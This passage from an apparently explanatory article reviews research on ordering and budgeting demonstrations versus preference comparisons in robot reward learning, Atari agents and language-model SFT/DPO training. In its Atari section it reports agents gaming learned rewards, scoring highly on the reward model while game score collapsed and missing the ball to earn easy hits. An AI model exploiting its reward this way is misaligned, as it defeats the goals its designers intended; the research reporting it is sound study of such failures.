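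In another test, a physical arm used the learned rewards to carry a knife through a kitchen with a cat on the counter. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the standard learner still carried the knife much closer to it after ten comparisons than the learner with the informed prior did. When the demonstrations had neglected the direction of the blade, the two learners behaved alike. The available motions varied widely in blade direction, so useful comparisons were easy to find. Few motions in the small kitchen stayed clear of both the cat and the stove, and comparisons that could teach the robot to balance the two were rarer.

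### The study with 12 people

Twelve people then answered comparisons about the coffee task in four conditions: with and without the informed prior, and with and without explanations. In each condition, they answered ten comparisons for a learner with a false prior about the laptop and ten for a learner with a false prior about the bystander.

Both the prior and the explanations improved the learned reward, and combining them brought an additional benefit. The effect sizes were 0.92 for the prior, 0.87 for the explanations and 0.58 for the additional benefit, measured as partial eta squared (the share of variation a factor accounts for after setting aside the effects of the other factors).

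The average improvement over having neither an informed prior nor explanations was 1.36 standard deviations with the prior alone, 1.55 with explanations alone and 5.84 with both. These are standard deviations of the differences between each person's own scores, so 5.84 means that almost everyone improved by a similar amount, not necessarily that the robot's behaviour improved enormously.

The design also made consistent results more likely. A simulated teacher that completely ignored one feature produced the demonstrations, rather than the participants, and everyone started from the same false prior. The researchers told participants the four objectives and gave the learner the correct list of neglected features. The study is good evidence that the repair works when that list is right, but it provides no evidence about how often the list would be right for real teachers, who may pay a little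 attention to everything.

Participants found comparisons with explanations easier to answer and better understood their purpose. But when they ranked all four conditions, they didn't significantly prefer the ones with explanations. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, the same difficulty that held back the learner in simulation.

### What the repair depends on

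The method takes the list of features as given, so it can't detect that the teacher neglected something missing from the list. The language model also judges relevance by what a typical human would consider necessary, and its instructions are to label a feature irrelevant if its importance is unclear. That keeps the learner from wasting questions on the apple. But suppose a particular owner doesn't want coffee carried over the fruit bowl. The learner starts out fairly confident that the owner doesn't mind, so it has little reason to ask. If it uses explanations, it also assumes that the owner's answers have nothing to do with the bowl, so those answers can't correct the mistake.

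Merker and colleagues suggest asking people directly whether an uncertain feature matters before collecting more data. In the example with ten demonstrations, one reliable answer to that question would replace the nine comparisons. Asking would also make the method depend less on the language model, provided the learner included features the model had rejected.

### Requesting a better demonstration

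A learner can also respond to a bad demonstration by requesting another. Keurulainen and colleagues describe systems that use the learner's uncertainty about what to do to choose a starting situation, then ask a person to demonstrate from there. Merker and colleagues' robot instead names the feature it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that take that feature into account.

In simulations, the learner received ten initial demonstrations and then requested up to five more. It generally recovered the reward faster when its requests targeted the diagnosed features than when they targeted random ones. In a later test, 12 people guided a physical Franka arm by hand. The robot either asked for more demonstrations without comment, showed the motion it had learned so far before asking, or named the neglected feature.

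The learned reward improved only when the robot named the feature, and then by just 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. It worsened by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its current motion. People who watched that motion often misidentified what was wrong with it.

Most of the improvement came from how the learner used the new demonstrations. When people concentrated on the named feature, they became less consistent about the others, so the learner relied on the new demonstrations for the named feature and the old ones for the rest. When it weighted all the demonstrations equally, the reward got worse by 0.017, about as much as with no guidance. When the researchers gave the learner correct information about which feature to rely on in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. A requested demonstration can introduce a new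 error into the learned reward while correcting an old one, unless the learner records which feature each demonstration was meant to teach.

### When both channels can be aimed

Under the order theorem, fixed data come before data the learner can target, whether they are demonstrations or preference feedback. If we swap the roles in the earlier example, so that the comparison is fixed and the learner can request the demonstration, the comparison comes first.

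Suppose again that the reward is equally likely to be A, B, C or D. This time the comparison is fixed in advance and reveals only whether the reward is in {A, B} or {C, D}. The learner can request one error-free demonstration in either of two rooms. In the first room, one path is best under A and another is best under B, C and D. In the second, C is the reward with a different best path from the other three.

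If the learner sees the comparison first, it can choose the right room for the demonstration and gains 2 bits in total. If it has to request the demonstration first, half the time it picks the wrong room and is left with two candidates it can't tell apart, so it gains only 1.5 bits on average. The comparison should come first because it is fixed, while the learner can use what it has learned to choose the room for the demonstration.

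When the learner can choose what to request for both demonstrations and preferences, the theorem doesn't determine which to gather first. Jeon and colleagues propose deciding one step at a time. The learner calculates the information gain of the best available request of each type and picks the type with the larger gain. It can do this because their model treats feedback of either type as a choice from a set, which gives the learner a likelihood for each. They note that the learner could also take account of the burden of each request, such as the person's time.

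They tested a simpler version on 25-by-25 gridworlds, where the reward depended on the red, green and blue values of each square's colour. The simulated person never made mistakes, so each piece of feedback ruled out some candidate reward functions entirely. The learner chose a start and a goal for each demonstration or comparison. At each step, it scored both types of feedback by how many candidates they would leave, using the average for demonstrations and the worst case for comparisons, and picked the type with the lower score. Using the worst case puts comparisons at a disadvantage when no pair splits the candidates evenly. The researchers ran ten steps for each of 50 true reward functions, then measured regret in four held-out gridworlds.

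The learner with access to both demonstrations and comparisons chose demonstrations early and comparisons later. Learners restricted to demonstrations improved quickly and then levelled off, while those restricted to comparisons improved more slowly but eventually performed better. The learner with both outperformed those with only demonstrations and needed fewer steps than those with only comparisons.

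An invented example shows why the switch happens. Suppose 64 rewards remain possible, divided evenly among eight different best paths. A demonstration leaves 8 rewards, while the best comparison leaves 32. Now suppose that 6 of those 8 share a best path for every start and goal, so another demonstration can at best separate them from the other 2. That demonstration would leave 5 rewards on average, but a comparison that splits the 8 evenly would leave 4. The learner switches to comparisons because demonstrations can no longer tell most of the remaining rewards apart.

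### Counting time, and going back to demonstrations

Jeon and colleagues see their result as support for the usual practice of training on demonstrations first and refining with comparisons. But they count each demonstration or comparison as one step, and the best order can depend on that choice. With the timings used earlier, one demonstration takes as long as six comparisons. Six comparisons that each ruled out half of the remaining rewards would reduce the 64 to one, while the demonstration would leave 8, so a learner trying to save time would start with comparisons.

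The best order can depend on whether people can move the robot by hand or have to steer it from a keyboard. In Merker and colleagues' study of requested demonstrations, people took only about 16 seconds to guide the arm through a motion. Watching two motions and choosing between them may well take as long, in which case demonstrations would still come first.

The step-by-step rule can also lead the learner from comparisons back to demonstrations. Suppose 32 rewards remain possible and the learner can request a demonstration in only one room. Four rewards each have their own best path there, while the other 28 share one. If people make no errors, a demonstration gives 0.79 bits of information on average, because it will probably just show the shared path. A comparison that splits the rewards evenly gives 1 bit, so the learner requests the comparison first.

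If the answer leaves 16 rewards that include the four distinctive ones, the demonstration would now provide 1.31 bits of information, more than any two-way comparison could. The learner should then ask for the demonstration, but DemPref's fixed schedule doesn't allow this.

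## Why does a learner that must act need demonstrations before comparisons, and how many?

In most of the DemPref experiments, researchers had generated a large set of motions in advance, so the learner could find reasonable ones to ask about. A learner that has to produce its own behaviour may have nothing reasonable to show. For example, an untrained game-playing agent presses buttons at random. People can pick the less bad of two clips of its play, but their answers reveal little about good play because neither clip contains any.

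The second argument for starting with demonstrations is that they give the learner behaviour to copy as well as information about the reward. Once the learner can do the task, even badly, people can usefully compare its attempts.

Suppose, for simplicity, that every attempt either succeeds or fails, and that a comparison is useful only if exactly one of the two attempts succeeds. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a fraction 2p(1 − p) of comparisons will be useful.

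| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Useful pairs out of 500 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 |
| 5% | 48 |
| 20% | 160 |
| 50% | 250 |

Raising the success rate from 0.1% to 20% gives 160 times as many useful pairs, while raising it from 20% to 50% gives only about 1.6 times as many. So if a few demonstrations are enough to make the learner succeed occasionally, they provide most of the gain, and comparisons can be used from then on. The example understates how well comparisons work on tasks where one failure can be visibly closer to success than another, because people can then guide the learner step by step.

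### The Atari experiments

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games from comparisons alone. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added demonstrations to address two problems with that method. An agent that explores at random sees too little of the game, so clips of its play lack variety and people can't convey much by comparing them. Comparisons also convey information slowly, at "only a few hundred bits per hour per human".

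That estimate fits the paper's other figures. Ibarz and colleagues assume that a person labels 750 pairs an hour, and observed error rates of 5% to 10%. Even if every pair split the possible reward functions in half, an hour of labelling would give about 535 bits at the lower error rate and 400 at the higher one.

Their method combines the two channels as follows:

1. An expert game tester plays each game for between three and nine episodes.
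2. The agent learns to imitate the tester, by training to value the tester's action in each situation above all the others.
3. The agent plays the game, and an annotator compares 500 random pairs of clips from its play, each about 1.7 seconds long. The annotator can also call two clips equal or discard the pair.
4. A neural network learns a reward function from these answers, using the Boltzmann-rational model.
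5. The agent trains on the demonstrations again, this time with the learned rewards as well.
6. The agent plays for 50 million steps to increase its learned reward. Meanwhile the annotator compares clips of its latest play, and the reward model trains on the new answers.

A full run used 6,800 comparisons, which would take a person about nine hours. Other runs used half, a quarter or a sixth as many. The demonstrations took much less time, between 12 and 84 minutes per game at the recorded speed, but they required an expert. In most runs, a simulated annotator preferred the clip with the higher game score, and the agent couldn't see that score. In others, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning compared the clips.

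The researchers compared this method with imitation alone and with comparisons alone. They also tried generating extra comparisons automatically, by pairing clips of the agent's early play with random clips from the demonstrations and marking the demonstration clip as better. The table gives approximate scores for eight of the nine games, using all 6,800 comparisons. The last column also includes the automatic comparisons.

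| Game | Demonstrator's average | Comparisons alone | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |

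In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, a player has to explore for a long time before scoring any points. In many pairs, neither clip contained any points, so the simulated annotator judged them equal. The agent therefore made no progress with comparisons alone, as the first row of the simplified example suggests. In the ninth game, Hero, extra comparisons helped only if the agent also had demonstrations. In Q*bert, the agent did better with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

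A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one episode, improved performance significantly, and half did about as well as the full set. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

### Was it the starting policy that helped?

The basic version of the method, without automatic comparisons, trained the reward model only on the annotator's answers, so the demonstrations could help only by changing how the agent played and therefore which clips the annotator saw. The researchers picked those clips at random, after finding that choosing them by the reward model's uncertainty brought no improvement. The informational reason for putting demonstrations first, that they allow better-chosen questions, therefore doesn't explain the benefit.

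However, the agent kept the demonstrations in its memory and continued to imitate them throughout training. When the researchers phased out the imitation, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those two games, the agent needed the demonstrations beyond the start of training.

The benefit also depended on the reinforcement learning method, because an agent that explores well needs demonstrations less. Christiano and colleagues had used a different method, and their agent scored about 13,000 on Q*bert from 5,500 comparisons alone, nearly as much as the later agent scored with demonstrations.

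Demonstrations were least useful when the demonstrator played badly. The tester lost at Pong by an average of 8 points and scored only 641 in Enduro, where imitating the tester held the agent back. Ibarz and colleagues report superhuman performance in these two games, so "superhuman" there means better than a fairly weak player. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored less than a tenth as much as the tester.

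The combined method outperformed imitation alone in seven of the nine games with only about 1,000 comparisons. (Another part of the paper lists Private Eye as the only exception, presumably because it includes runs with more comparisons.) Demonstrations were necessary in some games, but a few hours of comparisons could usually improve on imitation alone.

### Where the Atari method failed

In Private Eye, the agent did much worse with comparisons than with imitation alone, unless the reward model was also trained on the automatic comparisons. The automatic comparisons also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. They hurt performance in Breakout because they marked the tester's play as better, even though the tester never used the effective tactic of sending the ball behind the wall.

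A good demonstrator isn't always enough either. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to resurface. The tester was very good at the game, but the agent never learned to resurface. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to their setup, which hid the end of each game from the agent and replaced it with a small penalty. The agent could more than make up for the penalty by staying underwater and shooting enemies.

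Human annotators did about as well as the simulated one in most games and better in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Some of their errors were systematic, and the demonstrations didn't prevent them. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised dying, which the game score doesn't, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they valued hitting the ball more than scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by missing the ball and getting an easy hit at the restart.

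The researchers also trained a new agent with the reward model from a successful run, without further comparisons. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent learned to get a high reward from the model while its game score collapsed. When comparisons continued during training, the annotator could mark down such behaviour soon after it appeared. This is another reason not to collect all the comparisons at the start, because they would cover only how the agent plays early in training, and the reward model would have to extrapolate to everything the agent learned later.

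### How often a language model already gives a good answer

A pretrained language model starts well ahead of an agent pressing buttons at random, because it has seen many good answers in its training text and sometimes produces one. The more often it does, the less it needs demonstrations.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure this with response coverage, the average number of attempts the model needs to produce a best answer, averaged over all requests. For each request, that number is 1 divided by the probability that an attempt produces a best answer. For example, a model that succeeds half the time on half of the requests and one time in a thousand on the rest needs an average of 2 attempts on the easy requests and 1,000 on the hard ones, or 501 overall. A model can therefore seem capable on most requests and still have poor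 coverage.

Their theory concerns reinforcement learning with a numerical reward rather than comparisons, but the difficulty is similar. If a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, a basic reinforcement learning method learns nothing from a batch with no correct answers. Similarly, people who compare two incorrect answers can't show the model what a correct one looks like.

DPO can avoid this shortage because it learns from stored pairs of answers, which people or a stronger model can write. But including good answers in the pairs doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to produce them.

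### The DPO loss and the reference model

For each pair, DPO calculates a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

loss = −log σ(λΔ)

Δ = log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

Here x is the request, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one. The model in training gives an answer probability π, and the reference model gives it probability π_ref. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The coefficient λ controls how strongly the reference model holds the new model back. (Papers on DPO call it β, which here already stands for the rationality coefficient.)

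The formula is the Boltzmann-rational model of a comparison, with λ log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. DPO therefore scores an answer by how much more likely the model is to give it than the reference model is. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's.

The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the model from just before preference training. If the developers did SFT first, the reference is the model after SFT. Otherwise it is the pretrained model, which may rarely answer in the style the developers want.

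Suppose that a model gives only two kinds of answer to a maths question, a worked solution or a single number, and people prefer the worked solution 90% of the time. At the lowest possible loss,

odds of a worked solution after training = odds under the reference model × 9^(1/λ)

where 9 is the odds that people prefer the worked solution. With λ = 1, a reference model that gives worked solutions half the time leads to a model that gives them 90% of the time. A reference model that gives them 1% of the time leads to one that gives them only about 8% of the time. The comparisons are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the starting point.

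With a smaller λ, the reference matters less. At λ = 0.1, a common setting, the odds of a worked solution increase by a factor of more than three billion, so both models should end up giving worked solutions almost always. The penalty alone therefore probably doesn't explain why a rare style is hard to reach at that setting. But training usually stops well short of the lowest possible loss, and the loss can fall without making the wanted style more common.

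Suppose the pretrained model gives a correct worked solution 1% of the time, a flawed worked solution 1% of the time and a single number the other 98%. If the pairs only contrast correct worked solutions with flawed ones, DPO can bring the loss close to zero by making flawed solutions extremely rare. The model can still give a correct worked solution only 1% of the time and a single number the other 99%.

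SFT doesn't have this problem, because its loss for a demonstrated answer y, −log π(y | x), falls only if the model becomes more likely to give that answer. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) makes the same distinction for programming and describes a policy with zero DPO loss but positive SFT loss. A short round of SFT can therefore make worked solutions common, and DPO can then teach the model to prefer correct ones.

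A fixed reference can also cause problems when the model starts with good coverage. Huang and colleagues prove this for a basic reinforcement learning method. In their example, the starting model needs at most six attempts on average to produce the best answer, but training first shifts it towards other answers that score fairly well. The best answer becomes extremely rare, and the model may take an enormous number of steps to recover it. A penalty for moving away from the reference doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a large improvement also allows this shift.

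To fix this, they replace the reference with the latest model at regular intervals. A strong penalty then keeps each stage of training close to its reference, but the stages can add up to a large change. SFT before DPO has a similar effect, because it moves the reference closer to the desired answers before preference training begins.

### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and comparisons

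Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, tested how much of a fixed budget should go to SFT. They trained models to summarise posts, give helpful answers, follow precise instructions and solve grade-school maths problems, with budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples. In the main experiment, they gave 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the examples to SFT and the rest to DPO. Altogether they did more than 1,000 training runs, mostly with the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B models.

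With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. This seems reasonable because a demonstration specifies every word of an answer, while a comparison adds at most one bit of information. With more examples, it was usually better for most of them to be comparisons, often about three for every demonstration.

How a data budget is divided between demonstrations and comparisons could matter more than its size. On summaries, helpfulness and maths, a budget of 5,000 examples (1,250 demonstrations for SFT and 3,750 comparisons) did about as well as one of 20,000 (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons), even though the larger budget had more of both. Either the extra demonstrations had stopped helping or they made the model a worse starting point for DPO, and the experiment can't show which.

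Using no demonstrations was also a mistake. Running DPO directly on pretrained models barely helped the smaller ones on any task. With enough comparisons, the larger ones improved at summarising and following instructions, but only modestly at maths. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold start problem.

One experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 examples and reduced the share used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to 10%, 1% and 0%. It tested both DPO and KTO, which learn from stored preference data without a separate reward model. Using less than 10% of the examples for SFT was enough to raise scores on analytical tests, such as the GSM8K maths test, by 15 to 20%. Instruction following improved more gradually.

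The researchers then read 50 answers to the maths test from each of several models. The pretrained model often gave just a word or phrase, even when instructed to reason step by step in a particular format. DPO alone encouraged some step-by-step answers but didn't teach the exact format. When 10% of the budget went to SFT first, the model followed the format and its accuracy improved substantially.

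This suggests that the demonstrations mainly taught the model how to set out an answer and taught it much less about arithmetic. Lowering λ also improved the maths scores when DPO started from the pretrained model, but only slightly. This fits the calculation above, in which the penalty was only part of the difficulty.

A smaller experiment points the same way. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) used OPT-350M, a language model with 350 million parameters, and found that DPO alone did no better than SFT, while DPO after SFT helped somewhat. The pretrained model often gave irrelevant or empty answers, which may have made the comparisons less useful. But the data were noisy and the DPO training was brief, so this is weak evidence about the cause.

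Even in maths, where the cold start problem was worst, the best mix of SFT and DPO was only modestly better than SFT alone. Demonstrations therefore gave most of the benefit on that task, and they would be a good choice for a project that could collect only one kind of data.

### When demonstrations cost more than comparisons

In the results so far, a demonstration and a comparison each count as one example, but they may not cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues generated their maths data with GPT-4o, paying about 0.23 cents per written answer and 0.11 cents per comparison. They also simulated other prices. The table shows what a $10 budget would buy if a quarter of it were spent on demonstrations.

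| Price of a demonstration | Price of a comparison | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents | 0.1 cents | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| 0.2 cents | 0.1 cents | 1,250 | 7,500 |
| 1 cent | 0.1 cents | 250 | 7,500 |
| 0.1 cents | 0.5 cents | 2,500 | 1,500 |

At most prices, it was best to buy some demonstrations first and then spend more on comparisons. Spending heavily on demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning made sense only if the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

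The price ratio is less clear when people do the work. Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a written answer and $0.67 for a comparison, and put the ratio between 1:1 and 2:1. But those figures give a ratio between 0.75:1 and 1.5:1, and they come from different projects with different tasks. A developer would need to measure both costs on their own task, because a long answer can take much more time to write than to judge.

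The study has other limits. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. DPO and KTO used stored pairs, so nobody compared the model's new answers during training, whereas annotators in the Atari experiments compared new behaviour as the agent improved. Both kinds of maths data came from GPT-4o, so those results concern the value of worked examples and not of human effort. GPT-4o also judged the summaries and the helpfulness of answers, and may have favoured some styles.

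### How precise does the split need to be?

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) continued this work in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, using the same four tasks and largely the same data. They kept the same two model families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and added the newer Qwen 3. The largest model, a Qwen 2.5, had 14 billion parameters. Besides DPO, they tested GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each request and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the group's average.

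They asked which splits come close to the best one, rather than which single split is best. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, splits that scored within 10% of the best covered 55% to 75% of the possible range on most tasks. With this 10% cutoff, the range of near-best splits generally widened as models got larger.

This means developers don't need to find the exact split, but a 10% tolerance is generous. If the best split gives 80% accuracy on a maths test, one that gives 72% still counts as near-optimal. The range of near-optimal splits can also be wide because no split helps much. Qwen 2.5 7B scored about 2.0 on helpfulness before any training and only about 2.3 after it, so the division of the budget could make little difference.

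An even split often fell more than 5% short of the best score. For Llama models trained to be helpful, it came within 5% in only 20% of cases. Wang and colleagues recommend testing five splits on the smallest model in a family, finding the range that works, and using its midpoint for the larger model. In their tests, this gave a result within 5% of the larger model's best in 94.3% of cases.

The study supports the need for at least some SFT, since training with no SFT did consistently worse than the other options and the researchers left it out of the tests with different prices. As demonstrations became more expensive, a wider range of splits worked about equally well, but when comparisons cost twice as much as demonstrations, the range for small Llama models on maths narrowed to a single split.

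The study doesn't independently confirm that SFT alone is best below 1,000 examples. Wang and colleagues excluded results for budgets under 5,000 from their main analysis because the scores were unstable, and they cited the earlier study for the claim about SFT. They ran most settings only once, although three repeated runs on two of the tasks gave similar patterns.

Evidence from a very different subject also supports giving SFT a small share of the examples. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that predict what a protein does, trained on 20,000 examples in total, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the fraction of a model's predictions that are correct with the fraction of the correct answers it finds.

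| SFT examples | Reinforcement learning examples | Score on familiar kinds of data | Score on unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 4,000 | 16,000 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 8,000 | 12,000 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The first 4,000 SFT examples made a large difference, but using more of the budget for SFT gave slightly worse results. The experiment didn't test any number between 0 and 4,000, so the best share of the budget for SFT could be below 20%.

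### When a small set of examples makes a model worse

Raghavendra and colleagues' advice for small budgets is based on comparing different ways of dividing the data, so training on a few hundred examples may still be worse than leaving the model unchanged. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, found a case where it was much worse.

One study trained Qwen 2.5 7B on pairs of summaries labeled with human preferences. It used the preferred summary in each pair for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then both summaries for direct preference optimization (DPO). Another language model judged how often the trained model's summaries were better than reference summaries.

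| Human-labelled pairs | Share of summaries judged better than the reference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41% |
| 230 | 20% |
| 769 | 28% |
| 6,000 | 42% |
| 12,000 | 53% |

Qwen needed about 6,000 pairs to summarise as well as it had before training. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset damages a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. Two other pretrained models could barely summarise, so they had little skill to lose. Every run used both SFT and DPO, so the experiment can't show which stage caused the damage. But Wang and colleagues also saw Qwen's summaries get worse and then recover as they increased the amount of SFT alone, so SFT is a likely cause. Both studies used summaries of Reddit posts, so the problem may be that those summaries differ from the ones Qwen already writes.

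The source of the data can also matter more than how a developer divides it. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30, while a pair written and labelled by language models costs one or two cents. Synthetic data gave high scores after $200 to $400 of spending. Human data became competitive on helpfulness only at about $13,000, and was still behind on summaries at that price.

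Language models also judged these results, which might bias them towards synthetic data. In a check on 50 comparisons for each task, the judge agreed with two of the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. This makes a large bias less likely, but the sample is small and the researchers weren't independent. The experiment used the same sequence of SFT and DPO throughout, so it doesn't show how the best split would differ between human and synthetic data.

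### From one task to a general assistant

A full training process can use far more SFT than the budget studies did. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an openly published process that used 9.01 million SFT samples, covering conversation, science, maths, programming and work as an agent. According to the paper, SFT brings out much of the model's ability and "sets the floor RL builds on".

The 1,000 SFT examples that were enough for a maths format taught one model to answer one kind of question in one way. A general assistant needs to start with reasonable behaviour on many kinds of request, and a demonstration of long division won't help it use a web browser. A developer can estimate where more demonstrations are needed by sampling the model's answers to each kind of request. If good answers almost never appear, the next part of the budget should probably go to demonstrations. If they appear regularly,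 people already have something useful to compare.

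## What do preferences add to a language model that has learned from demonstrations?

Once a model gives reasonable answers, its developer can pay people to write more demonstrations or to compare answers. In several influential projects, researchers paid for comparisons, and people clearly preferred the resulting models.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They started with SFT on a filtered dataset of about 123,000 posts, each with a summary written by its poster. They then collected 64,832 comparisons and used them for RLHF.

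People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those of an SFT model ten times as large to the posters' 43% of the time. Longer summaries explained about a third of the gap between the two methods at 6.7 billion parameters. After an adjustment for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time.

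Ouyang and colleagues found a similar advantage on a much wider range of requests. Their contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73% of the time. To train the reward model, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each request, so each ranking supplied 6 to 36 pairs.

These results show that preference training after SFT helps, but not that it helps more than the same amount of work on demonstrations would. Stiennon and colleagues used thousands of hours of labelling, and they say collecting demonstrations with equal care would have been too expensive. The posters' summaries were also fairly easy to improve on, since nobody had trained or paid the posters to write them. The budget studies in the previous section are fairer in that they held the number of examples fixed.

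Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) stopped collecting demonstrations for *Llama 2* at 27,540, having found that a small set of carefully written answers worked better than millions of examples from other sources. When they examined 180 examples by hand, the SFT model's answers were often about as good as the annotators', so they moved their effort to comparisons and eventually collected 1,418,091, about 51 for every demonstration. The check was small and informal, but it suggests that more demonstrations of the same quality would have taught the model little.

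### Judging is easier than writing

People can often recognise a better answer than they could write, and comparisons make use of this. Suppose annotators' answers score 60 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the model has learned to write equally well. More demonstrations from the same annotators would leave the average at 60. But if someone picks the better of two answers from the model, the chosen answers average 65.6. If the person picks correctly only 75% of the time, regardless of how far apart the two scores are, the average is still 62.8.

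A model that learns to write like the chosen answers can produce new pairs, and the process can repeat. The average quality of its answers can therefore rise above what the annotators can write, as long as the answers vary in quality and people can tell which is better. A developer could also have two people write each demonstration and keep the better version, but that would double the writing, while getting a second answer from the model takes almost no extra work.

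Gains from preference feedback become harder to get as the answers being compared become more alike. Touvron and colleagues asked annotators how much better their chosen answer was than the alternative. Their reward model for helpfulness predicted the choice 81% of the time when annotators called it significantly better, but only 55% of the time when they called the difference negligible or were unsure.

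### Why a separate reward model can help

Judging may also be easier for a neural network to learn than writing. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) reached this conclusion in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* while trying to explain why training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning often works better than fitting the language model directly to the comparisons, as DPO does.

The difference is puzzling because both methods start with the same human judgements. A reward model's scores for the language model's new answers add no information about what people want. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods lead to the same policy in the ideal case where the reward model and the language model can express the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum.

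To see what happens in practice, they trained Pythia language models on Reddit summaries, starting each comparison between methods from the same SFT model. The direct method applied DPO to the human comparisons. The indirect method had three steps:

1. Train a reward model on the same comparisons.
2. Have the language model write 25 summaries of each post, and rank them with the reward model.
3. Apply DPO to pairs made from the highest and lowest ranked summaries.

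When GPT-4o was the judge, the indirect method's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the data. The indirect method also improved a model already trained with DPO, without any new human judgements.

The researchers then tested several possible reasons for the gap. Both methods had the same penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the penalty couldn't account for the whole gap. Generating summaries for almost three times as many posts barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make training easier. The indirect method still improved a DPO model when all the original pairs came from the SFT model, so the reward model didn't need varied data.

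The remaining explanation is that a good rule for judging can be simpler than a good rule for writing. Swamy and colleagues use the example of a maze. To judge a route, you only need to check that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, but to walk it, you need to know the right direction at every junction. If a network can learn the simpler rule from fewer comparisons, reinforcement learning can then train the language model to satisfy it. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the language model was almost as good at picking the best summary as one the same size as the language model.

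If this is right, the indirect method should lose its advantage when judging is no simpler than writing. The researchers tested this in two ways. First, they limited summaries to two words, and the advantage fell to about one point. Second, they scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the right order. Judging by this score requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The indirect method gave no advantage in this test.

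Both results fit the explanation, though two-word summaries may also leave less room for improvement. All the experiments used one family of models and one kind of task, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. Both methods used SFT and the same comparisons, so the study tests how to use comparisons, not whether to collect them. But it suggests that the budget studies, which mostly used DPO on stored pairs, may underestimate what comparisons can add.

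### Learning what to avoid

SFT makes every word of a demonstration more likely, including the mistakes. If one in ten demonstrated summaries contains an invented detail, a model that reproduces the demonstrations perfectly will invent details in one in ten of its own. If people prefer an accurate summary to an inaccurate one 90% of the time, minimizing the DPO loss with λ = 1 would reduce that rate to 1.2%.

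Stiennon and colleagues point out that SFT also treats serious and trivial departures from a demonstration alike. Suppose a demonstration says that someone moved to Paris, and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 70%. The loss for that word is the same whether the remaining 30% goes to "France", which is vaguer but true, or to "Rome", which is false. A person comparing the two would prefer "France".

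SFT discourages the answers that people didn't demonstrate. The probabilities have to add up to one, so making the demonstrated answer more likely makes the others less likely. But SFT lacks information about which of the others are bad.

A method called SPIN creates comparisons without anyone judging the answers, by treating each demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own answer to the same request as the rejected one. Swamy and colleagues prove that, in a simple version of SPIN, the average update is the same as in SFT. The method pushes down each answer's probability in proportion to how often the model gives that answer, and these reductions cancel out when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. In this setting, rejected answers add something only if a person or a reward model has picked them out as worse.

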